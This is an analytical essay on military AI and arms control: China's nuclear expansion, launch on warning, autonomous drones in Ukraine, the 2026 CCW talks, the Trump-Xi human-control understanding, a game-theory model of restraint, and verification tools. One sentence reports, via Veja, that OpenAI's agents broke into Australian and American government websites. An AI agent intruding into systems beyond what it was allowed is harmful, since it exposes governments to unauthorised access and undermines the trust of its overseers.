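China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled in seven years. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. China had loaded hundreds of missiles into these silos by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. SIPRI estimates that China now has about 620 warheads, while Kristensen and colleagues estimated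 about 600 in July.

The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 warheads deployed and thousands more in storage. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. To get there from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year, roughly twice its average pace since 2019. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that production slowed in 2024. The forecast still seems better founded than the Cold War fear of a missile gap, because the silos exist and a former head of US Strategic Command said in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier American estimate.

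Zhang, who used many Chinese-language sources, thinks China is expanding its nuclear force mainly because its chief adversary changed. China designed its force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities. Once it could do that, it stopped building weapons and producing material for warheads, although it could barely have retaliated against the United States. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. They worried most about counterforce attacks, which target nuclear weapons instead of cities, and about American missile defences, which no treaty has limited since the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

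These dates mean that the buildup began before AI became a factor in it. AlphaGo's victory, which caught the attention of Chinese officers, came in March 2016, when the planning was already under way. Fear of AI might still affect how large the buildup becomes. But it doesn't explain the silos well, because silos don't move and can be found without AI. They are better at using up an attacker's warheads than at hiding missiles. If American planners assigned two warheads to each silo, 320 silos would absorb 640 warheads, more than a third of the deployed American force.

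Ambition is another possible explanation. Do Rzeczy's *Chiny budują swój arsenał nuklearny. W tle wojna na Ukrainie*, a Polish summary of a New York Times investigation, says that Xi called in his nuclear commanders less than three weeks after taking power and told them to prepare for a possible confrontation with a powerful enemy. The Times saw both anxiety and ambition in his private remarks. In 2021 Chen Jiaqi, a researcher at China's National Defence University, wrote that whoever owned the most advanced strategic weapons would have a powerful voice in peacetime. Chinese analysts have also noticed that Russian nuclear threats discouraged Western governments from helping Ukraine more.

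Some American officials think China has adopted a new strategy and wants equality with the United States, a way to coerce its neighbours, or the means to fight a limited nuclear war. A thousand warheads would not give China equality, but they could make coercion easier, because a Chinese government that no longer feared an American first strike might take more risks over Taiwan.

The best evidence for Zhang's view is that China stopped in the 1980s when it had enough. A government seeking status or domination would have had less reason to stop. His view also fits the dates. But Chinese writers have an obvious reason to describe their country's weapons as defensive. Beijing said in a November 2025 white paper that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it gave no number, so outsiders can't tell when it would have enough this time.

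Survival was probably the main motive, with ambition making the expense easier to justify. Zhang expects the arsenal's final size to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. The United States could test this by limiting its defences and watching what China did, but in 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system, Golden Dome.

The American response has begun to resemble the one in the launcher example. Defence Industry Europe reports that American nuclear advocates want to put more warheads on existing missiles because of China's new deployments. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. More American warheads would threaten more Chinese silos, and according to La Nouvelle Tribune, China could become less willing to accept limits out of fear for its smaller arsenal.

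### The temptation to fire early

A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning instead of building more. In the invented example, it could then fire every ready missile rather than only the 30 that would survive. Launch on warning is especially tempting for a country with missiles in silos, because silos can't be hidden. The Pentagon says China has begun to build this capability.

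Launching missiles on warning of an attack risks starting a war by mistake. If a warning system produced one serious false alarm a year and leaders believed one in every thousand, the chance of an accidental launch over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. Firing on a false warning would also break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Launch on warning also gives China a reason to use AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that leaders may have days or weeks to consider some nuclear decisions but only minutes under launch on warning. Software that processed radar and satellite data five minutes faster could give them five more minutes to think. It could also give them a wrong answer with high confidence, and they might not doubt it as Petrov doubted a false missile warning in 1983. Researchers at two Chinese military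 institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false data all the way up the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

A war over Taiwan would make these judgements harder. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and American forces would have good reason to hunt for DF-26s that threatened their bases. Chinese commanders who were losing launchers might not know whether the Americans were targeting the conventional missiles or the nuclear ones. If AI made the hunt more successful, the commanders would have less time to find out.

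### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saalman regards this as an advance, because earlier Chinese documents had called for human control of unspecified "relevant weapon systems". Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to this. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch.

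The Lima statement covers the last step of a long process. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. Under the statement, a president would still be in control if he had 90 seconds to approve a recommendation based on an AI's reading of satellite data. American policy went further on paper in 2022, when the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China has not explained what it means by human control, and its November 2025 white paper went back to the vaguer phrase about relevant weapon systems.

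The agreement between Biden and Xi also doesn't cover the use of AI to find missiles. The United States could use AI to track 90 per cent of China's launchers, and China could double its force in response, without either country breaking it. Neither country can verify the other's compliance, because satellites cannot show whether a person or a machine makes the decisions inside a command bunker.

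No formal talks on the subject followed before Trump and Xi took up human control of military AI again in November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had found that Chinese officials increasingly insisted on stabilising political relations before discussing nuclear weapons. The expert comment *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (Wired-Gov, 2026) suggested a smaller first step, in which each government would tell the other what it fears about AI and nuclear escalation. Even that would be awkward. If Chinese officials named the American systems that worried them most, they would show American planners where China's force is weakest. American officials could reply that they can't track most of the launchers, but Beijing couldn't verify this, and the Pentagon may prefer to keep Beijing guessing.

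## Autonomous weapons: drones in Ukraine and the treaty talks in Geneva

Russian and Ukrainian soldiers see what the other side's drones do each day, so they have to guess much less than Chinese military researchers, who are trying to work out what American software might one day do to China's missiles. Much of the autonomy in the drones used in Ukraine responds to jamming that already happens. This autonomy is spreading while diplomats in Geneva, who have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, still disagree about whether to write binding rules for them.

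### How jamming moves guidance onto the drone

Most of the war's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from a camera in the nose. They cost around $500 each and explode on impact. The pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive the video, so a jammer that drowns out either can make the drone miss. The last few hundred metres are the hardest, because many vehicles carry their own jammers and the signal fades as the drone drops behind trees or hills. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

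Drone crews first escaped jamming by switching frequencies, and the other side built jammers that covered more frequencies. In 2024 Russian units began using drones that unspool an optical fibre behind them, and Ukrainian units copied the idea. Nobody can jam a fibre, and the pilot stays in control until the end of the flight, so jamming doesn't always lead to autonomy. But the spool is heavy, and the fibre can snag or break.

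The other answer is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot chooses a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it. A small computer on the drone compares each video frame with the one before and steers towards the vehicle, even if both links fail. *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, calls these "last-mile" drones semi-autonomous because AI takes over only for the final approach.

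Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that on-board guidance raised drones' hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. She drew on interviews with Ukrainian developers and soldiers, who may be optimistic. At a 15 per cent hit rate, a $500 drone costs about $3,300 per hit. If a guidance kit adds $100 and raises the rate to 75 per cent, the cost per hit falls to $800. Even a much smaller improvement in the hit rate would save more than the kit costs.

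Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and early in 2026 its officials put the country's production capacity at more than 8 million a year. President Zelensky said that video had confirmed about 820,000 drone hits in 2025. If Ukraine used as many drones as it planned to buy, fewer than one in five scored a confirmed hit. Some of the confirmed hits came from larger bomber drones, which fly many missions. Few of the drones had on-board guidance. The largest announced order was for 33,000 guidance kits, which the software company Auterion promised to deliver by the end of 2025 under a Pentagon contract. That was enough for less than 1 per cent of the drones Ukraine planned to buy.

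A drone that follows a patch of pixels is easy to confuse. The target can release smoke or drive under the netting that both armies now hang over supply roads. Developers respond with software that recognises tanks and can find the target again when it reappears, but the same software could also choose the tank as a target to begin with.

| Task the machine performs | Example | Who chooses the target |
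| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying the last stretch | Auterion's guidance kits, 2025 | The pilot, before the link fails |
| Dividing work among several drones | Software by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, in combat by 2025 | A person, who approves the strike |
| Searching an area and picking something to attack | Russia's V2U drone, 2025 | Possibly nobody |

Only the V2U would be an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could do this, after finding a powerful Nvidia processor in the wreckage. Experts told the German news agency DPA in November 2026 that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Both claims can be true, because the processor shows what the drone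 could have done but not whether a person had chosen its target.

Russia and Ukraine's drone buildup is not a security dilemma between them. Russia invaded, and no reassurance from Kyiv would have made Ukrainian drones unnecessary. A dilemma could develop among the countries watching. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that wars that don't pit great powers against each other are likely to speed up military AI competition, because they show what works and help it spread. It describes a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. It suggests that whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

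### Attack or defence?

Drones have inflicted heavy losses on armoured attacks in Ukraine. Watling and Reynolds estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Russian commanders largely stopped sending columns of tanks and instead sent infantry forward in twos and threes, sometimes on motorcycles. In 2025 Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory.

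Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender can send five drones at each attacking vehicle, and each hit has a one-in-three chance of disabling it. If better guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, the share of vehicles that get through falls from 77 to 24 per cent. Better guidance helps the defender more than the attacker, because attacking vehicles have to cross open ground while defending troops can stay hidden in cellars and dugouts.

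The slow front is limited evidence that drones favour defenders, because mines, artillery and a shortage of trained troops also slowed both armies. Drones help attackers too. In early 2025 Russian crews used fibre-optic drones to attack the main supply road into the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine had seized, and Ukrainian troops soon had to retreat from most of that area.

The best evidence on the other side is Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025 on Russian air bases as far away as Siberia, which used 117 small drones hidden in lorries. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around 10 of them. Some of the aircraft hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator, and Ukrainian officials said that software took over on some of them when the signal dropped. If drones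 needed no operators, an attacker could send thousands at once, limited mainly by how many it could build and smuggle into place.

So the same cheap drone probably favours defence at the front, where everyone expects an attack and the attacker has to move. It probably favours attack elsewhere, such as at a peacetime air base, where nobody expects an attack and aircraft are parked in the open. The air base matters more for crisis instability, because a government that fears losing its bombers in an afternoon has a reason to use them first. Concrete hangars can remove part of this danger by stopping small warheads, and governments can build them without alarming other states.

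Drones are harder to place on the other dimension of Jervis's scheme, whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A drone with a range of 15 kilometres looks defensive, but a lorry can carry it close enough to attack targets far inside another country.

### The American rules

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't require human approval of every strike, though it is often said to.

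Under the 2023 version, senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as last-mile drones, attack only targets that an operator has selected and generally don't need the review. The directive also calls for realistic testing, repeated after significant software changes. It is a policy rather than a law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive it.

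### Eleven months of diplomacy in 2026

On 5 February 2026, at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed 20 non-binding principles. They included human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. According to Reuters, the United States and China declined to sign, although both had endorsed a vaguer text at the first such summit in 2023. Ukraine signed while fighting for its survival with drones, which suggests it didn't expect the principles to restrict it much.

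The talks that might produce binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its rules on weapons are in separate protocols, each binding only the countries that join it. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them, and supporters of new rules hope to repeat that success.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on "elements" for a possible text on autonomous weapons. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts wanted weapons to stay under responsible human command, with suitable limits on the types of target and on where and how long the weapons operate. They also wanted measures against automation bias and, where feasible, a way to switch the weapons off. But the elements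 exclude cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. That probably leaves out the last-mile drone, the most common kind of AI-guided weapon in Ukraine.

In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call on the CCW's members to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine countries that abstained. The General Assembly decides by majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block negotiations there. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) had called the CCW's expert group the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons.

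The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, such as campaign groups, speak only at the end. No other country supported the demand, but the conference never adopted an agenda. By mid-week, 98 countries had backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The table, based on figures in 日本時事新聞, compares the main proposals with the result.

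| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Text before the conference | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | Text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

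Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, gives a close account of the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russian delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow allowing them to accept any negotiations. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority gave up the word "protocol", then any presumption that the result would be binding. Under the text at about two in the morning on 21 November, countries would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

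The experts are therefore to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She has a point, because the previous mandate was only to list elements, and the experts now have to write a whole text. But Russia and the United States can each still veto the recommendation, so the decision mostly postpones the argument over whether the instrument should be binding.

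### The arguments for refusing

American officials have preferred non-binding rules under several administrations. SpaceWar reported in 2021 that the Biden administration wanted a voluntary code of conduct. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a working paper of 4 November 2026 in which the United States argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, that voluntary rules are quicker to update, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. The last argument is quite persuasive for last-mile drones, because a drone that hits the truck its pilot chose is less dangerous to people nearby than one that loses its signal and falls on a house.

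Washington's argument is less persuasive for a drone that searches for targets on its own. Suppose its software recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles but also mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. Near the front, where perhaps 95 vehicles in 100 are military, almost everything it attacks will be military. In a town behind the lines, where 5 in 100 are military, half of what it attacks will be civilian. Washington is right that the weapon isn't indiscriminate by nature, but it becomes so if someone sends it to the wrong place. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but doesn't specify how far from the front such a drone may fly. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that limits such uses and bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict.

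Other governments object that nobody has agreed what an autonomous weapon is. The United States told the UN in 2024 that, as a result, countries expected different things from the talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says China supports a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature" and that definitions should be agreed first. But the experts agreed on a working description in September, and the seven countries behind the one-year plan argued that negotiators could settle the remaining questions as they went.

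China's own definition would ban very little. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China proposed in 2022 to prohibit only weapons with all five of these features: they are lethal, allow no human intervention, are impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects and evolve beyond control. A lethal drone that chose its own victims would remain legal if it had a working off switch. China can therefore support a ban in public without giving up anything its army is likely to want.

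The hardest objection to answer is that rivals will cheat or stay out. Breaking Defense (2023) described the American fear that a treaty would restrict only the countries that obeyed it. Japan has similarly argued that countries with advanced weapons need to take part in the rules, and none of Russia, China and North Korea voted for negotiations in October. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without these countries, as happened with landmines in 1997. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, raised this possibility in March, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. But several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of the Russian threat, which suggests that countries leave such bans when they most want the weapon.

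At the summit in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". For last-mile guidance he is probably right, because a drone that still works under jamming is worth having whatever the enemy does. Few governments are trying to ban this function. The dilemma over drones that choose their own targets may be closer to a stag hunt. These drones save pilots, but they also waste warheads on decoys and may hit friendly troops, so an army that didn't expect to face them might gladly do without them. To hold back, it would need some assurance that the other side was doing the same.

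### What an inspector would see

That assurance is hard to get, because an autonomous weapon and a supervised one can be physically identical. A last-mile drone already has a camera, a processor, software that steers towards a chosen object, and often software that recognises vehicles. When the pilot locks on, the drone receives a short message that amounts to "follow the object in this part of the picture". To make the drone autonomous, a programmer can have the recognition software send that message whenever it identifies a tank with, for example, 80 per cent confidence, without changing the steering software.

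Removing the need for a pilot's approval would not change a drone's parts, weight or range, so an inspector could not detect it by examining the hardware. Reading the code would help only if the army used the same code in battle. Even if an inspector found that a thousand drones all required approval, a technician could change the setting with a laptop the next day. A country could even reserve the search mode for emergencies, with the drone switching to it only when the radio link failed.

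Flight tests don't reveal much either. Observers can see a missile release several warheads, but a drone that picked its own target looks the same in flight as one whose pilot chose it. Losing the radio signal doesn't prove that the drone made the choice, since the pilot may have locked on just before the signal dropped. National reviews of new weapons, which many countries must carry out by law, could in principle reassure other countries, but the Lieber Institute notes that China reveals almost nothing about its reviews and that other major powers share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

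Armies could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike and show them to investigators after a suspicious attack. These would help an innocent government clear itself, but a guilty one could claim that jamming had destroyed the record. Limits on hardware would be easier to check. A drone with a 20-minute battery cannot search a city for hours, so a treaty could limit the flight time of any drone with on-board target recognition. This would also restrict supervised drones that carry the same processor, which armies fighting under heavy jamming would resist most.

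Russia and Ukraine collect the wrecks of each other's drones, which is how Ukrainian intelligence learned about the Russian V2U. Countries at peace have no wrecks to examine, so if China or the United States removed the human approval step from its drones, the other might not find out until the drones were used against it.

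## The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026 and the conditions of stable restraint

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing about autonomous weapons. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Governments sometimes keep unwritten understandings for years. Whether the two governments keep this one depends mostly on what each would gain by breaking it and how soon the other would find out.

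### What the two leaders agreed

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Washington in September. Officials from the two countries had just held talks on it, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The details of that channel were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

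Bessent gave two versions of the Shenzhen understanding in a CNBC interview. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, a person must take part before either country launches a "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would forbid the automatic guns that many warships use against incoming missiles, because a sailor cannot approve each shot in time. The second would allow them and much else. Bessent didn't say whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz.

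The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view of what both countries should do and did not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

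Bessent's account is plausible because he attended the meeting and Chinese diplomats have called at the United Nations for human control of weapons, but it comes from one side. At a press conference on the same day as the interview, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

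### When restraint pays

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, arming is always the better choice. If the game repeats, a government that cheats gains now but may lose its rival's restraint later. Suppose each government holds back until it discovers a breach, then arms permanently. In each period, a government gets T while it cheats undetected, R under mutual restraint, and P when both arm. Let d be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, and L the number of periods before its rival discovers the cheating.

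A government that keeps its word gets R in every period, which adds up to

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A government that cheats gets T for L periods and P from then on, which adds up to

[T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L] / (1 − d)

Keeping its word is at least as good if R is no smaller than T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L. Rearranged, the condition is

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the earlier game, T is 5, R is 4 and P is 2, so the right-hand side is 1/3. If d is 0.9, d^10 is about 0.35 and d^11 is about 0.31, so restraint holds if the other side discovers a breach within 10 periods. If the payoff from cheating is 10 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 3/4 and the limit falls to 2 periods. The table shows how other changes affect this limit.

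| Change to the example | Longest safe delay if cheating pays 5 | Longest safe delay if cheating pays 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 periods | 2 periods |
| Leaders care less about the future (d = 0.8) | 4 | 1 |
| Mutual arming is worth 0 instead of 2 | 15 | 4 |
| A cheat needs 3 periods of preparation before it gains anything | 13 | 5 |
| Each period carries a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm ends the agreement | 5 | 1 |

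Slow preparation helps because it gives the other side time to look. In the last row, a false alarm ends the agreement even if both sides are honest, so future restraint is worth less to each of them. This multiplies d by 0.9, which halves the time available when cheating yields 5. False alarms are likely when permitted and forbidden acts look alike, so an agreement needs a visible difference between them as well as good sensors.

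Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two patient governments that each expect the other to arm will still arm, because holding back alone gains them nothing. The condition also assumes that the injured side always retaliates. After American satellites found the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, Washington complained for years but stayed in the ABM Treaty. Such tolerance makes cheating a little safer, but it also keeps false alarms from ending agreements.

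### How stable is the Shenzhen understanding?

Neither government has much to gain from breaking Bessent's narrower version of the understanding. No president or party leader wants software to start a war without his approval, so both governments would probably do what it requires even if they had never discussed it.

The temptation would be greater during a war. The Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA. If an officer needed one minute to check each target on a list of 1,000, the work would take almost 17 hours, and an enemy that skipped the checks could attack much sooner. Liao expects commanders under such pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions must stay with people. The broader version of the promise would prevent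 this, but a country would also gain more by breaking it.

Detection is the weakest point because a foreign satellite cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. The detection lag L could therefore last as long as the peace does. As L grows, d^L approaches zero, and restraint then holds only if cheating gains nothing, which is true of the narrow promise but not the broad one.

How quickly either government could break out also depends on what the two have promised. A programmer could remove an approval step in a day, but building thousands of autonomous boats and aircraft takes years and is hard to hide. A limit on the number of such machines would give more warning than a rule about who approves their attacks. The promise Bessent described is about approval, so it would give very little warning.

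Neither government has said what human involvement means. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had urged them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they would not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Without a shared definition, American officers could keep the promise as they understand it and still appear to Beijing to be breaking it.

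Fear of accidents is the most promising condition for stable restraint, because it makes mutual arming, and possibly cheating, less valuable. Trump said the technology "may be too super", and in June Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, had told a UN meeting that military AI could lead to miscalculation. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian and American government websites that year. The false report on the Chinese cargo ship had become public in September.

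Fear of accidents encourages restraint only if each government also distrusts its own systems. An official who thinks the accidents will come from the other side's machines has a reason to speed up development at home. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

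American support for restraint is uncertain. At the summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he announced guardrails the day after meeting Xi. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly, meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, have not passed. Hegseth's department is still under orders to move faster. Chinese leaders don't face elections, but outsiders can't tell whether the generals agree with Xi or how the promise has changed their orders.

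The understanding could also collapse over an unrelated dispute. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If either leader treats cooperation on AI as part of the trade bargain, a dispute over minerals could end it without anyone breaking the promise, which in the model has the same effect as a false alarm.

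The narrow version is therefore probably stable, mainly because it requires so little. The broad version is unlikely to survive a serious crisis without definitions and some way to check compliance. A vague promise from two presidents can still help if it allows their officials to negotiate the details. The record is poor, since no formal talks followed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

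### Tools for reassurance and checking

Confidence-building measures are steps short of a treaty, such as hotlines or prior notice, that lower the risk of governments misreading each other. They help honest governments avoid a fight but usually can't detect cheating. That requires verification, which means checking whether the other party is keeping its promises. The first three tools below mostly build confidence, while the last two could also help verify limits on computing.

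| Tool | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident hotline | Nothing beyond what the caller reports | That a system failed, and perhaps how | Old technology; AI channel not yet proven |
| Notice of tests and exercises | Unannounced events, if sensors also see them | Dates and places | Long used for missiles, little for AI |
| Mutual commitments on testing | Very little unless the parties share results | Faults in a system, if they do | Common among AI companies, untried between these armed forces |
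| Inspection of data centres | Large undeclared training runs | Possibly model designs and customers' data | Satellites ready, detailed checks experimental |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Use of certified chips beyond agreed limits | Little in theory | Location checks exist, most of the rest is research |

A hotline matters most when a machine does something its owner didn't order. Jiang describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. With a dedicated military line, the first government could say that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

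The two countries already have a military hotline, but Chinese officials did not answer American calls on it when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. According to AsiaOne, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That might be soon enough to limit the quarrel after a mistaken boarding at sea, but not to stop an exchange between machines. It is also unclear whether the new channel would reach a military officer. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent worked on the AI dialogue with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Both men mainly handle economic affairs.

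Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests making speed matter less by allowing only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. A defensive program could still block an intruder at once, but it could not strike back at those targets before a person had time to call. Sisson and Jiang published their proposals in September through a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

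In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch, including the planned launch and impact areas. A similar agreement for AI could cover exercises with large drone swarms. Notice would make an exercise less likely to be mistaken for the start of an attack, and would give the other side reason to look more closely at any exercise that wasn't announced. Generals could easily accept this because the notice would not reveal whether a person approved the drones' targets, but for the same reason it would be of little use for checking the Shenzhen promise.

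Mutual commitments on testing have an unusual advantage because a government that breaks them mostly harms itself, for instance by fielding drones that attack their own side. In the early 1960s American officials talked publicly about the electronic locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He seems to have meant commercial models, but armies could do something similar. For example, a method for measuring how often operators notice a wrong target would help both sides. The results would be more sensitive, since an enemy who learned that American operators missed, say, 40 per cent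 of wrong targets would know what to exploit. The United States has also made it harder for itself to ask for such a commitment by halving the civilian staff of its own testing office.

Inspecting data centres starts with their electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, with its cooling and other equipment, needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can find the buildings, and inspectors could then count the chips, but they would need records to learn what the chips had been used for.

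Yonadav Shavit proposed one method of checking how a model was trained in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. The owner would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat some of the steps to check that the results matched the snapshots. If they repeated a random 5 per cent of the steps, they would have a 64 per cent chance of repeating at least one falsified step if the owner had falsified 20, and a 95 per cent chance if it had falsified 60.

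This only works for chips the inspectors know about, so they would also need to trace chips from the factory. Repeating a training step normally requires the model and the data, which laboratories most want to protect. Engineers might solve this with a sealed computer that reports only whether the records match, but building one that American and Chinese spies both trust is hard.

Hardware-enabled guarantees would build some verification and enforcement into the chip itself. A protected circuit could confirm the chip's rough location from how quickly it responded to a signal, prevent the chip from joining a cluster above an agreed size, or disable it unless it received a new licence. In principle, the circuit could also prove that the owner had kept to a limit without revealing anything about the model.

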